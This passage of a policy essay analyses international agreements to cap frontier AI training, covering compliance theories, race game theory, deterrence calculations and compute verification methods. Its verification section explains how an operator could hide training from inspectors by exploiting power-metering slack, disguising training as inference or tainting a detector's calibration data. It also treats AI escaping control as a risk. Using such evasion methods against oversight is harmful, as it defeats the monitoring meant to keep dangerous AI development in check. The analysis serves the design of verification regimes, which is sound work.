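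Many opponents of Chayes and Chayes accept that compliance is common. Simmons noted in a 1998 survey of the theories that even Hans Morgenthau, who thought states acted on their interests in power, accepted this. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to express that as a compliance rate. The two treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption and give reasons for it. Governments can't reconsider every commitment every day, so officials follow the rule unless someone makes a strong case for breaking it. Their own government also helped to write the rule, usually after years of argument between ministries. And officials generally think they ought to obey the law.

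One reason states fall short of their treaty commitments is that treaties are ambiguous. The ABM Treaty allowed certain early-warning radars only "on the periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which arguably complied, and the United States tolerated them. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which was a clear violation. The United States also found ways to stay within the letter of a treaty. GATT banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their sales.

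Governments may also be unable to do what they promised. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% is harder to keep. Power stations and drivers produce the gas, so the government has to write regulations, pay inspectors and take polluters to court. Some governments lack the money or staff to do this.

If these are the usual causes, punishment is a poor remedy. Chayes and Chayes call sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. The management school would rather clarify the rules, help settle disputes, pay for technical assistance and make everyone's conduct more visible. Many treaties now have their own bodies to help parties carry out their obligations. Foster and Voigt (2024), in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, suggest that these may work better than lawsuits.

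One of the management school's best examples supports the opposing view almost as well. Chayes and Chayes argue that without the ABM Treaty, a Soviet missile defence would have drawn a limited American response. Building the same defence in breach of the treaty would have brought "a hostile reaction across the board" and damaged relations for a long time. This is evidence that legal obligations matter, as they claim. But a hostile reaction is also a penalty, even when a treaty's text contains no sanctions, and a government that expects one has a selfish reason to comply.

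### Why deeper agreements need larger penalties

Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply, but argue that high compliance may only mean that states have chosen easy treaties. This is the selection problem again, except that here states choose a treaty's terms as well as whether to join it. In one case that Chayes and Chayes mention, members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

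Members of the enforcement school think that deeper treaties need larger penalties. Suppose two rivals plan to use the same amount of computing for frontier training, and a treaty requires both to cut it by the same share. Each gives up its least useful work first, so it loses 1 unit of value from the first tenth it cuts, 3 from the second and 5 from the third. It gains 6 from each tenth its rival cuts, because a slower rival is less dangerous. If one side cheats, it still gains from the other's cut but avoids its own loss, which would be 1 under a treaty requiring a cut of one tenth and 9 under one requiring three tenths.

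| Required cut | Benefit to each side if both comply | Extra gain from cheating | Penalty needed if inspectors catch every cheat | Penalty needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | more than 1 | more than 2 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | more than 4 | more than 8 |
| 30% | 9 | 9 | more than 9 | more than 18 |

(The last two columns assume that the cheat keeps its gain even when caught.)

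Tripling the cut from 10% to 30% less than doubles the treaty's benefit but makes cheating nine times as tempting. The penalty has to grow just as fast, and be even larger if cheating is hard to detect. Deterrence depends on how much the violator gains, so a penalty that fairly matches the harm to the victim may be too small to deter anyone, as Downs and colleagues point out.

In their own model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, agree to reduce them, and punish cheating by raising them again. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts require longer punishment, and even a threat to abandon the treaty forever can't support a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact figure depends on the payoffs they assumed, including how much each country values future trade. More generally, when the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of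 cooperation, there is a limit to how much two parties can demand of each other if their only threat is to end the deal.

Does history bear this out? Downs and colleagues looked at American arms agreements since 1945 and found that many of them demanded little. The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. (They also regard the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as shallow.)

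The obvious counterexamples came at the end of the Cold War. One treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles from Europe and START reduced strategic warheads by about 40%, both without any provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that these look like deep agreements, but they argue that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its old plans are a bad guide to what Moscow would have built without the treaties. This is a fair point and matches what Jervis concluded about Gorbachev, but it makes their theory harder to test, because any deep treaty that works without penalties can be reclassified as shallow.

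Trade is better evidence for Downs and colleagues, because both the rules and the penalties became stricter over several decades. Under GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could block the ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they created the WTO, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member votes to stop it. Downs and colleagues argue that states wouldn't have accepted the deeper commitments without more protection against cheats. But governments may simply have become keener on free trade, and so more willing to accept both deeper commitments and stricter enforcement.

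They also show that some violations are plainly deliberate. The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced, which unclear treaty terms can't explain. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of.

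Both schools claim the case of oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 negotiators required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast seawater, so that it wouldn't mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost every owner installed them. The management school can say that a clearer, more visible rule solved the problem. The enforcement school can reply that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day. Both are right, because an official could check the equipment and impose a penalty in port, whereas catching a ship discharging oil meant finding it at sea. This is an encouraging precedent for rules about AI chips, which are also equipment, provided that inspectors can get to them.

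Downs and colleagues chose their cases as counterexamples, and they don't claim that most violations are deliberate. They accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But negotiators can write penalties into a treaty, while they have no way to order a change of ideas.

### Would an AI agreement be shallow or deep?

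The management school's account would largely fit a shallow AI agreement. In most cases, neither the United States nor China would gain much by breaking a promise to warn the other of serious AI incidents. They would be more likely to fail to give a warning because they disagreed about what counts as serious, or because the official with the information didn't know whom to call. If many countries promised to test models before release, some wouldn't have enough people who could run the tests. Clearer definitions and technical help would improve compliance with such agreements more than sanctions would.

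The enforcement school is the better guide to a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would have some ambiguities, such as whether to count two linked runs as one, and the management school's methods would help with those. But the United States and China could easily understand and obey the main rule. The danger is that one of them would break it on purpose, because a secret lead could be worth so much.

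The management school's reasons for expecting compliance are also weaker in this case. Bureaucratic habit sustains compliance when the decision is routine and junior officials make it. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that states know they can break a commitment "in a crunch". A secret national project to build the world's most powerful AI would need approval from the country's leaders, who would weigh the benefits and drawbacks afresh.

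An agreement can move from one category to the other without any change to its text. Suppose that the largest planned training run doubles in size every year, and governments sign a cap at four times the size of today's largest. For two years the cap requires nothing. By the fourth year it requires developers to cut their largest planned runs by three quarters, and cheating has become far more attractive. Early compliance would not predict compliance at that point, and a penalty that seemed ample at the signing could be much too small.

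## When would it pay a rival to keep an agreement to slow down?

Whether a government would keep a cap on training runs or secretly break it depends on what it thinks would happen if it got ahead. If getting ahead is simply good for the country that does it, the two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. If each would prefer that neither built the most powerful systems, and would race only for fear that the other was racing, they are in a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, so a hunter who suspects that the others will leave does better to chase a hare.

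The table shows one state's payoffs in each game. The numbers are illustrations, like all the payoffs in this section.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

If a state is certain that its rival will hold back, it still races in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it holds back too, because that gives it 10 rather than 2. If it is certain that its rival will race, it races in both games. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That describes the stag hunt well, but not a prisoner's dilemma played once, where a state does better by racing however confident it is that its rival will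 hold back.

Two governments in a stag hunt can still end up racing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Two governments that believed this of each other would race even if both would much rather not.

### Is winning dangerous to the winner?

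Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue from these assumptions that winning is extremely dangerous.

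A rival that learned of the project would have reason to attack it before it was finished, because afterwards the rival's nuclear weapons might no longer protect it. If the project survived, its makers might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and American democracy might not survive.

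The stag hunt column above uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers. Their printed table swaps two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, so the column follows their text. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + 1(1−q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation.

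That conclusion depends heavily on the zero in the bottom row. If superintelligence is decisive, a state that holds back while its rival builds it loses everything. An essay in Lawfare that calls the race misguided still warns that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. If being left behind is worth −100, and racing against a racing rival is worth −50 because it gives an even chance of not being left behind, a state has to be 86% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the race is so dangerous that racing against a racing rival is worth −90, the figure falls to 56%. Katzke and Futerman are right that danger makes trust easier, but only because it makes racing nearly as bad as being left behind.

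Another of their examples supports the same conclusion. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China was holding back too.

For the situation to be a stag hunt, a state must also not want to win even if its rival has stopped, and the three dangers differ in how well they discourage it from trying. The danger of attack applies only if the rival finds out, so it deters cheating only when detection is good. Concentrated power might look like a benefit to a leader who expects to hold it. Only the danger of losing control would deter an ambitious ruler with a well-hidden project, and that danger is smaller for a cheat that faces no competition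 and can take its time. The argument therefore works only if leaders believe that superintelligence would be hard to control even without a race.

Governments may not believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, or they may believe it and build it anyway. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects that some people might instead risk everyone's death if the alternative is losing. One such government would be enough to prevent the cooperation that is possible in a stag hunt. If China thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will cheat when it can, and the United States has to plan for that even if it has no wish to win.

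### Does it help to know how close the rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care rivals choose to take without an agreement. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

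A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and the reduction makes those wins riskier. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so teams take less care when there are more of them (a higher n), when they dislike each other more (a higher e), or when cutting corners matters more than skill (a lower μ).

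If every team's capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team, divided by e. A team with a big lead is therefore more careful than one with a rival just behind it. The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
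| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. When each team knows only its own, weak teams take risks, and disaster happens mainly when every team happens to be weak. When teams know everyone's capabilities, a strong team also takes risks if it sees a strong rival close behind. Knowing everyone's capabilities is therefore more dangerous than knowing only one's own when the teams are bitter enemies, but it can be safer when there is less enmity and skill matters little.

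In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 73% chance when m is 10. States cut more corners as m rises, because a small lead is worth more. In the authors' main simulation, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of showing a weak state that it can't win outweighs the harm of showing two strong ones that they are close.

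Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". It hoped that the United States would give up, but it showed no proof, and the American air force, believing itself behind, hurried to build more. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and the cases differed in many other ways.

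In their model, a race is also more dangerous when both the winner and the loser run risky tests. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes less care. This version probably fits AI better than the one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since an AI system that comes second could still escape control.

The two models suggest that inspectors should report whether a training run broke the cap and say as little as possible about how good the resulting AI is. If the agreement collapsed, two rivals who had just learned that they were nearly level would be in the most dangerous kind of race. The models don't show that inspections are a bad idea, because neither includes an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, information can also let each state make its own conduct depend on the other's.

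### When cheating costs more than it gains

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a state can gain more from restraint than from cheating if the game goes on long enough. Suppose that two states decide each period whether to keep an agreement. Let T be the payoff for cheating while the other complies, R the payoff when both comply, and N the payoff when both race. The other side detects cheating with probability p in each period, and once it does, both race for good. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

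A state that cheats for one period gains T − R at once. If the other side catches it, it loses R − N in every later period. Those losses are worth d(R − N) for the next period, d²(R − N) for the one after and so on, which adds up to [d/(1−d)](R − N). The cheat suffers them only with probability p, so complying pays if

[dp/(1−d)](R − N) ≥ T − R.

(The condition is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every period until someone catches it.)

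With the prisoner's dilemma numbers from the first table, T is 5, R is 3 and N is 1. If d is 0.9, the left side is 18p and the right side is 2, so p has to be at least 0.11, or an 11% chance of detection per period. That is enough to make both states comply, because a state that cheats risks losing a long future of restraint for a small gain.

Less patient governments are harder to deter. If d is 0.7, the chance of detection has to be at least 43%. If d is 0.5, it has to be 100%, and below that even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. A government may discount the future because it faces an election, or because it doubts that the agreement will last. Such doubts make the agreement harder to keep. If d is 0.9 but there is also a 20% chance each period that the deal will collapse for an unrelated reason, the required chance of detection rises from 11% to 39%.

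The threat of racing for good may not be believable either, since both states would be better off returning to the agreement. If they return after five periods of racing, p has to be at least 27%. If they return after two, it has to be at least 58%, and a single period of racing isn't enough at any p.

### A prize that ends the game

In the repeated game, a rival caught cheating is assumed to have a long future to lose, and one that isn't caught is assumed to gain only modestly. With the numbers above, a rival that is caught loses at most 18, so the threat of that loss can't deter cheating that gains more. If a secret project could win the whole contest, no other rival would be able to respond afterwards.

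This case needs a different calculation. Suppose a state is deciding whether to start one secret project. Success is worth W, complying is worth C, and L is what the state gets if the others catch it before breakout and stop it. If the total chance of that is q, cheating is worth (1−q)W + qL on average. This is no better than complying if

q ≥ (W − C)/(W − L).

Suppose C is 6 and L is 1. The total chance of detection then has to be at least 4/9, or about 44%, for a prize worth 10, and at least 94/99, or about 95%, for a prize worth 100.

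The chance of detection that inspectors need each month depends on how long breakout takes. If breakout takes six months and the chance is the same every month, a cheat has to escape detection six times in a row. Inspectors therefore need a monthly chance of 1 − (1−q)^(1/6) to have an overall chance q of catching the cheat before breakout.

| Value of success | Total chance of detection needed | Per month, if breakout takes six months | Per month, if it takes three |
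|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 9% | 18% |
| 100 | 95% | 39% | 63% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what value a government would assign to W, and what inspectors could achieve is a separate question. But the required monthly chance of detection is sensitive to the assumptions. Over six months, making the prize ten times larger roughly quadruples it, and halving the time to breakout raises it further.

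The monthly figures are also optimistic, because they treat the chance of detection in each month as independent. A project that inspectors miss in January because it is in a secret bunker will probably still be there in June. If there is a 20% chance that a project is hidden too well for any of the inspectors' methods to find, the total chance of detection can't exceed 80% however long they look, which isn't enough to deter a state that values success at 100.

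Several things can lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If breakout takes a year, a monthly chance of 22% is enough even for the larger prize. If a heavier penalty makes being caught worth −100 instead of 1, the total chance needed falls from 95% to 47%. The prize may also be worth less than it seems. Suppose a successful project has a 90% chance of bringing its owner 100 and a 10% chance of producing a system that escapes control, an outcome worth −800. Its average value is then 10, and a total chance of 44% is again enough. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore useful even if it doesn't turn the game into a stag hunt, because any belief that winning is dangerous makes cheating easier to deter.

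The decision depends in each case on the leaders' own estimate. James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could safely come second in AI, which is a reason to think the true prize is modest. But Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). A leader who means this literally puts W much closer to 100 than to 10.

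### Threats that hurt the state making them

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement, so the parties have to enforce it themselves. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving or cheating, and if the others would actually want to punish a member that did. The second condition is hard to meet because, as Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, punishing a violator usually harms the states that do it, and larger punishments harm them more. Downs and colleagues want larger penalties for deeper agreements, but on Barrett's account, violators are less likely to believe that larger penalties will be carried out.

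Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works out what this means for the number of members. In a simple version of the model, each country that cooperates loses 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. If two countries cooperate, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If one quits, the other would get 3 − 4 = −1 by continuing alone, so it quits too. Each can therefore believe the other's threat to quit in response, and two patient countries can sustain a full agreement.

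With a third country, each gets 9 − 4 = 5 when all three cooperate. If one quits, it gets 6 without slowing down. The other two still get 2 each by carrying on, which is better than the 0 they would get by stopping, so their threat to end the agreement is no longer believable.

In this version, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation is one plus the cost divided by the benefit, rounded down. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, 150 countries can cooperate, but each gains only 1 overall. Barrett's gloomiest result is that many countries can cooperate fully only when there is little to gain from it.

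The two-country case is encouraging for AI. Neither the United States nor China would want to hold back alone, so each can believe that the other would resume racing if it discovered a violation. Barrett also describes a punishment that two states wouldn't be tempted to call off, in which the violator must comply for as long as it cheated, while the other side is free not to. For AI, this means the violator would have to hold back while the other country caught up. The other country gains from carrying out this punishment, so the threat is easier to believe than a threat to race forever.

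A third country with a serious AI programme would be in a better position to free-ride, as long as the first two preferred a pause between themselves to no pause at all. Barrett's model fits this case imperfectly, because a free rider in the model only fails to contribute. A country that kept developing AI during a pause might overtake the others, and at some point they would end their pause.

Barrett also argues that an agreement that can stop its members from leaving needs nothing more to deter cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave as if it had left. This doesn't apply to a secret AI project, because Barrett's model assumes that all states can see what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that openly leaves ends up in a race, which is worth 1 to it, while a state that stays in and secretly cheats moves ahead of a rival that is standing still, which is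 worth 5. Cheating on an AI agreement is therefore more tempting than leaving it, and a member may be cheating even when no member wants to leave.

Barrett's practical advice still applies despite that difference. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change put most of their effort into targets and timetables and little into enforcement or participation. Barrett thinks they should have worked out what they could enforce before setting limits. People who propose thresholds for AI could likewise work out how much detection and punishment is available, then choose a cap that can be enforced with it.

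### Penalties that keep honest states out

Harsher penalties deter cheating, but they may also discourage states from joining. Even a state that means to comply will worry about being penalised if inspectors make mistakes, such as taking a weather-forecasting centre for a secret training site or a fault in a monitoring device for tampering.

Let P be the size of the penalty and f the chance that a state suffers it while complying. If joining is worth J to an honest state, it joins only if fP is less than J. If cheating would gain a state G and bring the penalty with probability p, the penalty deters it only if (p − f)P is more than G. The penalty must therefore lie between G/(p − f) and J/f. *The AI Regulator’s Dilemma*, an unsigned draft posted online, sets out much the same range for AI companies.

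Suppose joining is worth 2 to a state, inspectors catch 45% of cheats, and they wrongly accuse 5% of honest members. If a state gains 4 by cheating, any penalty between 10 and 40 will deter cheating and still keep honest states in the agreement. If it gains 20, no penalty will do both, because it would have to be above 50 to deter cheating but below 40 to keep honest states in. If inspectors wrongly accused only 1% of honest members, any penalty between about 46 and 200 would work, even with a gain of 20.

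False alarms also make an agreement harder to sustain when the only penalty for cheating is ending it. In the repeated game above, each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection chance by two points. With false alarms at 5% per period, the detection chance p has to be 21% instead of 11%, and the agreement would last only 20 periods on average even if nobody cheated. The parties would do well to investigate before they retaliate, but investigating takes time, and a cheat close to breakout would use that time to get there.

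### The leader's price and the laggard's

The country that is ahead gives up more by stopping. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 and losing it 1, and that an agreement would be worth 6 to each side. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning, racing is worth 7.3 to the leader and 3.7 to its rival, so the rival wants to sign and the leader doesn't. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance, which can't be true of both, racing looks worth 6.4 to each and neither signs.

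A shared danger can make the leader prefer the agreement, which is worth 6 to it. If the race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone, its value to the leader falls from 7.3 to about 5.8. Better terms could also persuade the leader. The agreement is worth 12 in total and the race only 11, so a deal worth 7.5 to the leader and 4.5 to the laggard would be better for both than racing. But with a prize of 100, racing would be worth 70.3 to the leader, far more than the agreement's total value of 12.

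Almost any cap will favour one side or the other, so each side has reason to be suspicious. Freezing both where they are preserves the leader's advantage, while a higher cap lets the laggard catch up before it has to stop. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in May 2026 that America could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", as Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reported. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, said after the Trump-Xi summit that China's first priority was to catch up. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

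A laggard that stays outside an agreement won't necessarily be reckless. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Real people may be less sensible. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether the level of risk, participants' own taste for risk or their position affected their choice between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that being behind drove the unsafe choices. The participants were individuals playing a game, and a government has more advisers and more time, but the result is a reason to offer a laggard something for staying out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology or paying weak competitors not to compete.

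The payoff tables also leave out the possibility that the leader can slow the laggard by slowing down itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because the American models available to them would be less capable. To the extent this is right, the United States loses less by holding back first than the tables suggest, and it needs less confidence in China before it tries. The laggard doesn't have this option, because slowing down does little to slow the leader.

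## Could forbidden AI development be detected?

Inspectors can deter a state that expects huge gains from a secret AI project only if they are very likely to catch it before the project succeeds. Their chance of catching it depends on what the agreement bans and how many chips a violator would need. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be hard to police, because a thousand H100s could exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. It is the most detailed draft so far, so it gives a good idea of what inspectors would have to do.

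### What the most detailed draft would set up

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out.

Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites open to inspectors. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they were. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by the tenth, but they allow two years for the smallest clusters, well beyond the 120-day deadline.

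A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Developers could keep using existing models, but could give them no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

The draft would restrict research on better general training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to watch. But they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Officials could not detect such a project from satellite images or sales records, so the research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft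 to verify.

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that other states could presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The United States and China would also keep using their own satellites and intelligence services, and the draft forbids members to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

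In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verifying such an agreement into three tasks: checking that monitored sites comply, bringing every new chip under control, and finding hidden capacity. They compared eight proposals, including this draft, and found that the proposals focused mostly on monitored sites.

### Keeping monitored sites honest

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. The same chips might be training a new model, which the draft restricts, or running an existing one for users (inference), which it allows. Most proposals would have the operator declare what the chips are doing and let inspectors check the declaration.

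*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how inspectors can check an operator's records of a training run by repeating part of it. The operator regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it used in between. Inspectors choose one of the saved copies, repeat the next stretch of training on a computer they trust, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. They need to check only a small sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. However, AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to tolerate some differences, which an operator may be able to exploit.

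Repeating the declared work can prove that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Every operation uses energy, but metering a chip's power may not reveal undeclared work, because the energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that one operation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, could take from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, which is how precisely the chip stores each number, and some came from the values of the numbers.

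This variation can let an operator hide secret work. Suppose an operator declares a job in a common 16-bit format, in which each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Inspectors have to accept any reading up to the higher figure. The operator does the job at the lower figure and uses the remaining energy for secret work in a format that needs only about 0.51 picojoules per operation. That is enough for about two hidden operations per declared one, as long as the chip has time to perform them.

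Allowing for the limited time and for uncertainty about the power an idle chip uses, Kimpson and colleagues conclude that inspectors with only a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the format that uses less energy per operation also runs twice as fast. This is a worst case, but they also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If inspectors can repeat the declared work under the same conditions and impose several other restrictions, the worst case falls to 5.9%. Even that may not be low enough to enforce a low cap. If the same percentage applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors couldn't rule out that the site had done 10^24 FLOP of hidden work in about two days.

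Inspectors may learn more from the pattern of a chip's current than from the total. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded more than 23 hours of current. A detector trained to recognize permitted work flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

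Earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden training instead. They were 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but caught as little as 43% of the training when it was disguised in certain ways. Kimpson's approach doesn't require inspectors to guess which disguises a cheat will use. Its weakness is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's own chips, and they use part of that recording to set the alarm's sensitivity. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work in that part. In one test that ran training alongside inference, the detector then missed all the training. It still recognised undisguised training, so a simple equipment test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

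A real data centre would be a much harder test than one chip running a very small model. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore most of them and look for alarms from many chips at the same time. A large training run should produce that pattern, but nobody has yet shown that a system of sensors can detect it at that scale.

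Inspectors could also monitor the data leaving a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that sits on the centre's external connections and computes a fingerprint of everything passing through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints. They can later choose any fingerprint and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to them. An operator could still do secret work, but would struggle to send out the results. Guards would have to make sure that nobody carried the results out or installed another connection. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

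The table summarises how far each method has progressed, based mainly on work by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, plus the tests from 2026.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips there are and whether they are on | Available; nuclear inspectors already use over 1,400 cameras |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the declared work took place | Research methods; faked code and data remain a problem |
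| Power and current sensors | Whether the chips did other work | Tests on single chips |
| Network taps | Whether undeclared results left the site | Designs |
| Security features in chips | What each chip did | Current chips not secure against a state; good ones perhaps two to five years away |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Could start soon; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

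Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually make each of these technical methods strong enough to reveal cheating on its own, but that a cheat could probably evade them until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues were optimistic about data centres assuming five years of serious effort, but they rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable in 2025. The 2026 experiments are early steps in that effort.

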